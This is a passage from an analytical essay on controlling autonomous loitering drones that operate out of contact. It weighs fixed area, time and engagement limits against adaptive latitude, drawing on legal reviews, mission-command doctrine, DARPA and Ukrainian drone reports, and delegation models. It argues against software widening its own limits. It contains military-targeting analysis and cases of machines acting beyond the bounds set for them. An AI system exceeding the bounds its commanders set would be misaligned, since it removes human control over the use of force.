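States can also review the weapon again. The ICRC considers this an obligation when a modification alters how the weapon functions or what it does. A retrained classifier that selects targets differently clearly qualifies. Moving the weapon from desert to farmland is less clear, because the weapon is unchanged but the original review did not cover farmland. If engineers update the software every week, reviewers will need a quick way to separate changes that affect target selection from those that affect only things like fuel use.

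Locks are probably the best way to enforce limits on area, time and the number of engagements, because software can check those limits before launch. A new target class or a new kind of terrain needs another review.

### A wrong strike inside the limits

Suppose one of the aircraft destroys a civilian weather radar at 13:35 and kills two meteorologists. The radar was inside the engagement area, the classifier gave it a score of 0.97, and the aircraft had an engagement left. The log shows no violations. Critics could say that the limits made the commander feel safer than he was and now give everyone involved an excuse.

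Soldiers may trust a system only because its failures have gone undetected. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists gaps in validation and excessive trust in AI outputs among the reasons failures go undetected. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that mistakes several radiators close together for people. Soldiers would have no reason to expect this error if it never occurred in testing.

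Assurance can also change what the commander is willing to do. If a better classifier halves the risk of a mistaken strike on each civilian vehicle, but the commander then sends the aircraft into an area with three times as many vehicles, the total risk rises by 50%. The limits are still worth keeping, because without them the aircraft could make the same mistakes over a larger area and for longer.

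Responsibility is more complicated. Boulanin and colleagues warn that distance in time, space and understanding may create a "moral buffer", where the user shifts responsibility to the machine. Spazian and colleagues point out that people make many critical decisions long before activation, so responsibility for preventing unintended harm may not rest with one person. They also describe a paradox in which it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure they could not specifically anticipate, even though everyone knows that autonomous systems fail and so has reason to anticipate harm.

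Who is to blame for the deaths of the meteorologists depends largely on what people knew before launch:

- If the commander knew there was a 55% chance of a wrong strike and launched anyway, he can hardly claim that this one was unforeseeable.
- If testers told him that the false-alarm rate was 0.1% when their own data showed 2%, much of the blame lies with them.
- If scouts reported that there were no weather radars in an area they had not searched, the fault lies mainly in the intelligence, unless the commander knew about the gap.
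- If everyone did careful work and the software failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, there may be no individual to blame. The state still chose to use a weapon that it knew could fail.

Documenting the limits well can therefore make responsibility clearer. If the order records the area, the deadline, the classifier's threshold and the expected number of look-alikes, investigators can find out which estimate was wrong and who supplied it. But a log showing that the aircraft obeyed its limits should not by itself clear the commander, because he was responsible for judging the strikes that those limits allowed.

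Spazian and colleagues note that investigators may need to work out after an attack why a system behaved as it did and whether its users reasonably anticipated the effects. A jet can return with its log, but a loitering munition out of contact usually destroys its log when it explodes, so investigators may have only the records made before launch. Spazian and colleagues also suggest that requiring people to understand and anticipate complex systems could give them a heavier burden of responsibility than they have with conventional weapons. This is the opposite of the critics' concern, and the heavier burden may lead a careful commander to refuse to use the weapon.

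### Existing law or specific rules

Lawyers disagree about how much existing law limits these weapons. SIPRI's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* describes the interpretation of that law's rules for autonomous weapons as unclear or disputed in some respects. At a 2019 workshop, Boulanin and colleagues found two broad schools of thought.

One school holds that only technology limits autonomy. On this view, a more sophisticated weapon can do more by itself, so its user needs less control during the attack. After lawfully choosing the weapon, the user only has to take feasible precautions against civilian harm. The other school holds that the law requires humans to make judgments of context and value, however good the technology is. Boulanin and colleagues cite Brehm for this second view. In a study introduced by RULAC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), she uses case law about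 other technologies to work out where and when people may use autonomous weapons.

In practice, both schools expect at least three kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over its environment, and through interaction between humans and the weapon. Both would probably accept that today's aircraft need limits like those in the example, but they would disagree about whether a future classifier that reliably recognised buses could justify a larger area. A commander who is out of contact with the weapon cannot interact with it during the attack, so the controls on its parameters and environment have to compensate.

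Whether states need new rules is a separate question. A lawyer could believe that existing law already requires strict limits and therefore see no need for a treaty. A good practical argument for this position is that the right limits depend on the setting. A forty-minute limit may be too long near a town and unnecessarily short over an empty desert, and existing law's general rules let a commander account for the difference.

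The ICRC also derives strict limits from existing law and says that a rigorous weapons review should already impose many of them. It still wants a treaty because states interpret the law differently and common rules would be clearer. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes requiring that people be able to explain how a system works. This requirement would prohibit some kinds of software and give weapons reviewers a standard to apply.

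Earlier treaties suggest that specific rules are possible, but also that limits may not be enough. States restricted land mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996 with requirements such as fencing, monitoring and time limits. A large majority then decided that these rules were inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The comparison is imperfect, because a mine may stay active for months while the aircraft have 40 minutes. But it is evidence against assuming that limits will make every weapon acceptable.

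The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions shows how specific a rule can be. According to the ICRC, the convention exempts weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. A drone treaty could similarly set a maximum number of engagements, even if it left the area and duration to the commander. If it also adopted the ICRC's condition that no civilians be present, the commander in the example would have to choose an uninhabited area or another weapon.

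## The argument that limits prevent adaptation

An uninhabited area would make strikes easier to foresee, but the radar crews may not stay in it. Critics of fixed limits can argue from surprises like this:

1. Plans fail on contact with the enemy.
2. A vehicle out of contact cannot ask for new orders.
3. Fixed limits encode the old plan.
4. Limits therefore block the right response when it matters most.

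The first premise goes back to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857. He held that no plan is at all certain beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), also says that "no plan can account for every possibility". It quotes a 1905 regulation that told officers to avoid detailed instructions if the situation might change before anyone carried them out, as it might with an order to a drone out of contact.

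Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, that a weapon needing constant supervision is brittle because the enemy will attack its communications link. They would rather have the commander delegate decisions to the machine within his intent, as he would to a junior officer.

### Which surprises a limit blocks

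The third premise is only partly true, because commanders set limits for different reasons. The eastern boundary is out of date once the radars move if the commander drew it there because scouts had seen radars west of it, but it is as useful as before if he drew it there because a village or a border lies beyond. The software has only the coordinates, so it cannot be used to determine which reason applies.

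The fourth premise assumes that the right response to a surprise is to use force outside the limits. Often it isn't:

| Surprise | Right response | Do the limits block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new radar appears inside the area | Attack it | No |
| Jamming cuts satellite navigation | Navigate another way, or leave | No |
| A bus stops beside a radar | Hold fire | No |
| A missile launcher works without radar | Perhaps attack it | Yes, by target class |
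| A radar drives out of the area | Perhaps attack it | Yes, by position |

A limit on force never requires an aircraft to attack, so it cannot prevent one from waiting, turning away or going home. The argument is about the last two rows. Those cases can still be the most important, since a single radar outside the boundary may be enough to bring down a transport.

### Mission command

Armies already have a method for subordinates who lose contact. Under mission command, which grew out of Moltke's ideas, a commander gives subordinates a purpose and the means to achieve it, and leaves the details to them. The U.S. Army even requires subordinates who cannot reach their commander to depart from orders that no longer fit the situation, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

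The manual's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Without waiting to regroup, small groups cut communications lines, set up roadblocks and attacked the German and Italian forces they came across. The defenders overestimated the paratroopers' numbers by up to a factor of ten.

An aircraft that attacked anything that looked German or Italian would be doing something only superficially similar. Some of the defenders in Sicily surrendered to groups much smaller than their own, and an aircraft hunting radars cannot accept a surrender.

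Mission command also has conditions. The manual lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Three conditions matter most for software.

The manual says that effective decentralized execution is impossible without shared understanding, which it calls perishable. Officers build this understanding through training, common doctrine and conversation. The aircraft receive one upload and cannot ask what the commander meant. They can store "enemy missiles must not be able to threaten the transports" as text, but to act on it they must know which missiles can reach the route, what else could stop them and what the commander would not do even to protect the crews.

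Before departing from orders, a subordinate has to judge whether the action furthers the commander's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation. Software might estimate the benefit of destroying a radar outside its permitted area. It could estimate the disruption only if somebody had loaded the plans of every neighbouring unit and updated them as they changed.

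According to the manual, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates answer to him for how they use that authority. An officer who exceeds his authority can explain himself and face punishment. Software can do neither, which leaves only the commander's responsibility as a check. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous weapon, so responsibility does not disappear. They are right about responsibility after an attack, but that responsibility does not give the software a reason to be careful during one.

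Hepworth and colleagues draw on a 2020 assessment of which principles apply to machines. Its answer is "No" for mutual trust, "Yes and No" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative, and "Yes" only for competence and risk acceptance. Hepworth and colleagues consider machines well suited to accepting risk because machines can quantify it. This is probably too generous, because the aircraft's estimate of the risk of a wrong strike depends on how many look-alikes are nearby, and that number may have changed.

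Even with human subordinates, practice falls short of doctrine. General Townsend said in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere". Mission command also gives some subordinates more freedom than others. The manual tells commanders to match freedom to acceptable risk, and to consider trust, shared understanding, rules of engagement and how ambiguous the legal and ethical questions are. By those criteria, a drone that cannot ask questions and sometimes mistakes weather radars for targets should get little freedom to use force.

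### Replanning without contact

The best-documented tests of adaptation come from CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma, Arizona, with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human mission commander set the objectives, and the team then cut or degraded communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft shared what information they could, divided the work, and engaged planned targets and ones that appeared unexpectedly, while a simulated air-defense system opposed them.

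DARPA (2019) reports a final demonstration of CODE in February 2019, with four runs using six real Tigershark drones and up to 14 virtual aircraft. Until then, a drone that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, but with CODE the group could respond to new targets and threats.

This is good evidence against the idea that a vehicle must either stay in contact or follow a rigid plan. The aircraft changed how they carried out the mission, but DARPA does not describe them choosing a new one. It says they "retained mission plan intent", which seems to mean they kept the objectives the human had given them. But the accounts do not mention any limits on where or when the aircraft could use force, so they do not show how well CODE works inside such limits.

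The tests were also easier than combat in some ways. The team simulated the threats, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. If a jet had 20 seconds to replan before reaching a boundary, a drone at a tenth of its speed would have 200 seconds. DARPA gives no figures for missed targets or wrong attacks, and it was reporting on its own program.

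### Guidance under jamming in Ukraine

In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says he hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away and could not have done so without the drone's AI guidance. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* explains that such drones lock onto a visual target and keep flying towards it after losing the signal. Jamming had caused thousands of earlier drones to crash.

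The software on such a drone can correct its course but cannot choose another target. It adapts within an extremely tight limit, a target class with one member. That adaptation still solves the problem that jamming creates in the last part of the flight.

Other Ukrainian drones adapt their navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that navigate by landmarks. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that special operations forces use medium-range drones that switch to terrain matching when weather, terrain or jamming cuts the link. Neither method requires extra freedom to use force. According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

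The Hornet, a loitering munition, comes closer to the aircraft in the example. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, relays a BBC report in which Janes analyst Nick Brown says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area over 100 miles (160 km) away. The software, trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, then directs the drones onto military targets as it finds them. The software chooses the individual objects, but people still choose the area and the kinds of object. The word "rough" suggests that the area's boundary may be loose.

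Opinions of the technology differ. Bohdan, a drone pilot in another brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* supports the technology but favors a limit in space. He thinks the operator should first guide a drone to the target area and let it search only there. He warns that if it flies 200 km alone, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

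None of these accounts describes a limit stopping a drone from making a necessary attack. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because an expendable drone that passes over a target outside its area reports nothing, and its operators may never learn what it could have hit. Strikes on wrong targets far behind the front are hard to count for the same reason.

CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from each use of its autonomous drones. Caution does have this disadvantage, but the remedy is to experiment in training and exercises, which an armed force can do without loosening the limits on combat missions.

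### Why DJI gave up hard no-fly zones

Evidence of harm from limits is clearer in civilian flying. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its customers from flying near places such as airports and prisons. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US flight apps would show the old no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert instead of being blocked. DJI had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier.

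In a later post, DJI gave three main reasons. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight. DJI's zones did not always match the official US data. And pilots who had received instant official approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone, which delayed public safety agencies on lifesaving work.

The last two reasons fit the adaptation argument well. The map was wrong in places, and the lock stopped people who had valid permission because it could not detect that permission. A commander whose no-strike circles come from an old upload faces the same problem.

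DJI may have had other motives. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* says it is unclear whether US restrictions on the company played a part. DJI denies that they did. DJI also claims, without giving data, that there was no evidence of increased risk in the EU. Critical articles such as The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) pointed to a collision between an unauthorized DJI drone and a firefighting aircraft. The collision shows that some pilots ignore the rules, but not that DJI's change caused the accident.

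The DJI case does not apply to armed drones that are out of contact, because DJI left the decision to a pilot, who can check the official map, request permission and lose a licence. If engineers replaced the hard limit on the four aircraft with a warning, it would go only to the software and no pilot would see it.

### When latitude pays

Suppose the software may act outside its limits when it judges this to be right. Count a right free action as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of *k*, both compared with doing nothing. If a share *p* of the free actions is wrong, the average result is

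(1 − *p*) − *kp*

This is positive only if *p* is below 1 / (1 + *k*). If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even point is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and hard limits do better when *p* is above it.

In the earlier example with five radars and 30 look-alikes, about 12% of identifications were wrong at the medium threshold and 2.5% at the high one. With *k* = 20, free attacks lose an average of 1.5 at the medium threshold and gain 0.5 at the high one. If only one radar is left, 11% of identifications are wrong even at the high threshold, and free attacks again produce an average loss. These figures count only mistaken identity, and leave out the harm that could come from attacking a real radar outside the area if it stands beside a school that the commander's staff never looked for.

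The same calculation applies inside the area, so a commander who thinks a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct strike is good should not approve the medium threshold there either.

The choice of *k* largely decides the result:

| Loss from a wrong action, relative to the gain from a right one | Break-even share of wrong actions |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% |
| 5 times | 17% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
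| 100 times | 1.0% |

This is the best point in favour of latitude. If a radar is about to guide a missile at a transport with 60 people on board, destroying the radar gains far more than usual, and *k* might be 2 instead of 20. But the software would need information that the transport is there and that the radar threatens it. If it applies the emergency value of *k* to an ordinary radar, it will allow too many mistakes.

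Free actions are also hard to test. As with the weapon's cut-off, about 60 flawless tests would be enough to show that fewer than about 5% of these actions are wrong. But the tests should use situations that nobody planned for, and testers can only stage situations they have thought of.

### Holmström's model of delegation

In the break-even sum, latitude is all or nothing. In the 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström developed a model for working out how much latitude to give. In this model, a principal delegates a decision to an agent who is better informed but biased.

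The right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the agent observes it. The principal wants the action *a* to equal *θ* and loses (*a* − *θ*)². The agent prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its upward bias. The principal sets a cap *c*, and the agent may choose any action up to *c*.

The agent takes *θ* + *b* if the cap allows it, which happens when *θ* is below *c* − *b*. The loss is then *b*². For any higher *θ* the agent takes *c*, and the loss is (*c* − *θ*)². Adding up both parts gives the expected loss:

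*L*(*c*) = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³] / 3

Raising the cap slightly changes this by

*L*′(*c*) = *b*² − (1 − *c*)²

At the minimum this is zero, so 1 − *c* = *b* and the best cap is *c* = 1 − *b*. A higher cap lets the agent overshoot more often, and a lower one holds it back too often when *θ* is large. The formula holds for *b* up to one half. At that point the cap is also one half and the agent always wants at least that much, so it has no discretion left.

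The expected loss at the best cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3. With full freedom it is *b*², and with one fixed action of 0.5 it is 1/12:

| Bias | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with a fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The model therefore partly supports both sides. A cap is better than full freedom for any bias, but a rigid order is much worse than a loose cap if the bias is small.

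Suppose the right distance to chase a radar past the boundary is anywhere from 0 to 10 km, depending on facts that only the aircraft can observe, and its software would go 1 km too far. The best cap is then 9 km, which would allow an attack on a radar 2 km outside. This seems far too generous, mainly because in the model, going 1 km too far is no worse than stopping 1 km short. If overshooting is *k* times as bad, the same derivation gives *c* = 1 − *b*√*k*, as long as *b* is at most 1 / (1 + √*k*). With *k* = 20, the best cap falls to 5.5 km. If the software also overshoots by 2 km instead of 1, the best cap falls to 1.8 km, which would rule out the attack.

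The model leaves out a good deal more, including the enemy. The agent knows *θ* exactly, whereas a classifier makes mistakes that have nothing to do with bias. The principal knows the size of the bias, but a commander may not. No action in the model is illegal, so even a very bad one only lowers the principal's payoff.

The result depends on *θ* being evenly spread. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example with a bias of 0.1 in which only two situations occur, each half of the time. In the units used here, the right actions are 0.5 and 1. If the principal permits only those two actions, the agent picks the right one each time and the loss is zero. The best cap allows everything up to 1, so the agent overshoots in the milder situation, and the average loss is 0.005. When a commander expects only a few kinds of surprise, a short list of prepared responses can be better than permission to do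 anything up to a limit.

Separate caps are not always the best way to set several limits. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers an agent that makes two decisions with the same bias in both. If the bias is at least one half, separate caps remove all discretion, but a shared budget still leaves some. An aircraft could similarly have one small allowance to use for kilometres beyond the boundary or minutes past the deadline. For smaller biases, neither a pair of caps nor a simple budget can describe the best set of permitted combinations. Separate hard limits are easier to check, even where they waste some opportunities, because a commander would otherwise have to assess every combination.

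### An enemy who learns the limits

The U.S. Army reminds its officers that they face "thinking and adaptive enemies". If the aircraft leave after 40 minutes on every mission, the radar crews will notice. They can switch off their radars and wait, move to places the aircraft never attack, or put out decoys so that the aircraft use up their four engagements on them.

Forces in the war in Ukraine already exploit the limits of enemy sensors and ammunition stocks. CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* says that Ukrainian forces increasingly advance and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, conditions in which Russian drones detect the least. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, counts decoys among the threats that have been exhausting Ukraine's air defense. Forces would probably exploit a programmed limit just as readily, although neither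 source reports this.

The order in the example schedules the transports to cross at 14:00, ten minutes after the aircraft's authority to attack ends. A crew that knows the deadline can stay hidden until 13:50 and still transmit in time for the crossing. If the transports crossed at 13:40, while the aircraft could still attack, the crews would have to choose between transmitting and letting the transports pass.

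The commander can also make limits harder to guess by setting them at random. In Jia's main result, the principal knows only the average of *θ* and prepares for the worst distribution that fits it. Drawing the cap at random then does better than any fixed cap, because no single distribution is the worst for all of them. If the commander draws the deadline at random between 13:50 and 14:10, a crew that switches on at 14:00 has a 50% chance of doing so while the aircraft may still attack. Whichever deadline is drawn is still a hard limit. But he has to assess the whole period up to 14:10, and by then the chance that his information is still accurate has fallen from 73% to 63%.

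An enemy would also adapt to software with more freedom. If a drone may leave its area to pursue a valuable target, the enemy can lure it out with a decoy, perhaps over a village or across a border. With a hard boundary, a decoy can still make the drone waste a missile, but only inside the area the commander has assessed.

### Four ways to adapt without dropping the limits

**A commander can prepare limits for several contingencies.** Devitt calls these instructions "advance control directives", after the medical directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The later deadline for transmitting radars was one example. The commander might also allow attacks on those radars in an extra strip of land, or end all authority to attack if the transports turn back and send a coded signal. Devitt expects the higher commander to understand each directive and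 accept responsibility for it.

Adding conditions increases planning time. Five conditions that can each be true or false produce 32 combinations, and some may have effects that nobody intended. The software also has to recognise when a condition is met. If the extra strip opens whenever a radar transmits there, an enemy can open it with a cheap transmitter.

The drone's software should be able to tighten the limits but never widen them. It may shrink the area, end its authority early or raise the classifier's threshold, but only people can reverse these changes. The drone can then respond to surprises that make an attack more dangerous, such as a column of refugees entering the area, while every possible strike stays within the set that the commander assessed.

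False alarms add up, however, because nothing undoes them while the aircraft is out of contact. If the software wrongly gives up a tenth of its remaining area five times, 59% of the original area is left. An enemy who learns what triggers the tightening could shrink the area on purpose. Tightening also doesn't help the commander when the right response is an attack outside the limits.

The aircraft could open short contact windows, listening for a few seconds at agreed times and accepting new limits if the message is genuine. It must never treat silence as permission. If each of three windows has an independent 30% chance of working, at least one works 66% of the time. If the same jammer determines whether all three work, the chance may be no better than 30%.

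An aircraft can receive signals without revealing its position, but sending a report gives it away, and without a report the commander may not know what to authorize. If communication windows are ten minutes apart, the average wait is five minutes, in which a truck at 40 km/h travels 3.3 km. People can be slow even when the link works. Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* reports that General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, doubted that any human could keep up with an attacking drone swarm.

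**One option is to combine a wide flight area with a narrow engagement area.** The aircraft can then choose routes, avoid threats, search from better angles and share out the work, much as the CODE aircraft did, without gaining any new freedom to attack. This keeps most of the benefit of adaptation for which the flight tests and the Ukrainian navigation systems provide evidence. However, it requires more airspace, exposes the aircraft to more enemy defenses, and may leave them watching targets they are not allowed to attack.

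### A radar 2 km outside the area

At 13:30, one of the four aircraft tracks a radar truck driving out of the engagement area. Three minutes later the truck stops 2 km beyond the eastern edge, where it can still guide missiles at the transports.

| Approach | What the aircraft does | Main cost in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Does not attack | The radar still threatens the transports |
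| Prepared contingency | Attacks, if the order covers a radar that it has tracked out of the area | Staff must assess the extra land before launch |
| Tightening only | Does not attack | Same as fixed limits |
| Contact windows at 13:35, 13:40 and 13:45 | Attacks if new authority arrives | Fails at least a third of the time on the figures above |
| Wide flight area | Follows and watches, and attacks only if the truck returns in time | Fuel, exposure and one aircraft fewer for the search |
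| Free latitude | Attacks if its own scoring favours it | Nobody has assessed the place where the missile lands |

The prepared contingency works best here, if the commander thought of it. A strip 3 km wide along the eastern edge covers 90 square kilometres and leaves room for the 0.8 km buffer. At the earlier density, the strip would contain about 4.5 look-alikes, and letting the aircraft search it freely would add 0.09 expected wrong engagements at the medium threshold. Restricting the authority to trucks that the aircraft have already tracked out of the engagement area avoids most of that risk. This restriction does not correct earlier mistakes, so a weather radar that the software misidentified inside the area could still be attacked outside it.

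If he did not prepare the strip, contact windows offer some chance of an attack, and a wide flight area at least lets the drone keep the truck in view. Leaving the software free to attack beyond the boundary would allow the attack most reliably, but the software would also attack if friendly troops held that ground.

If foreign territory begins at the edge, as in the calculation of the fence margin, the commander cannot prepare a strip there, and the aircraft should not attack under any of these arrangements. It can still leave at 13:50 with the truck's last position, which would put it about 75 km away by 13:55. If that is beyond the jamming, it can break radio silence and warn the transports five minutes before they cross.
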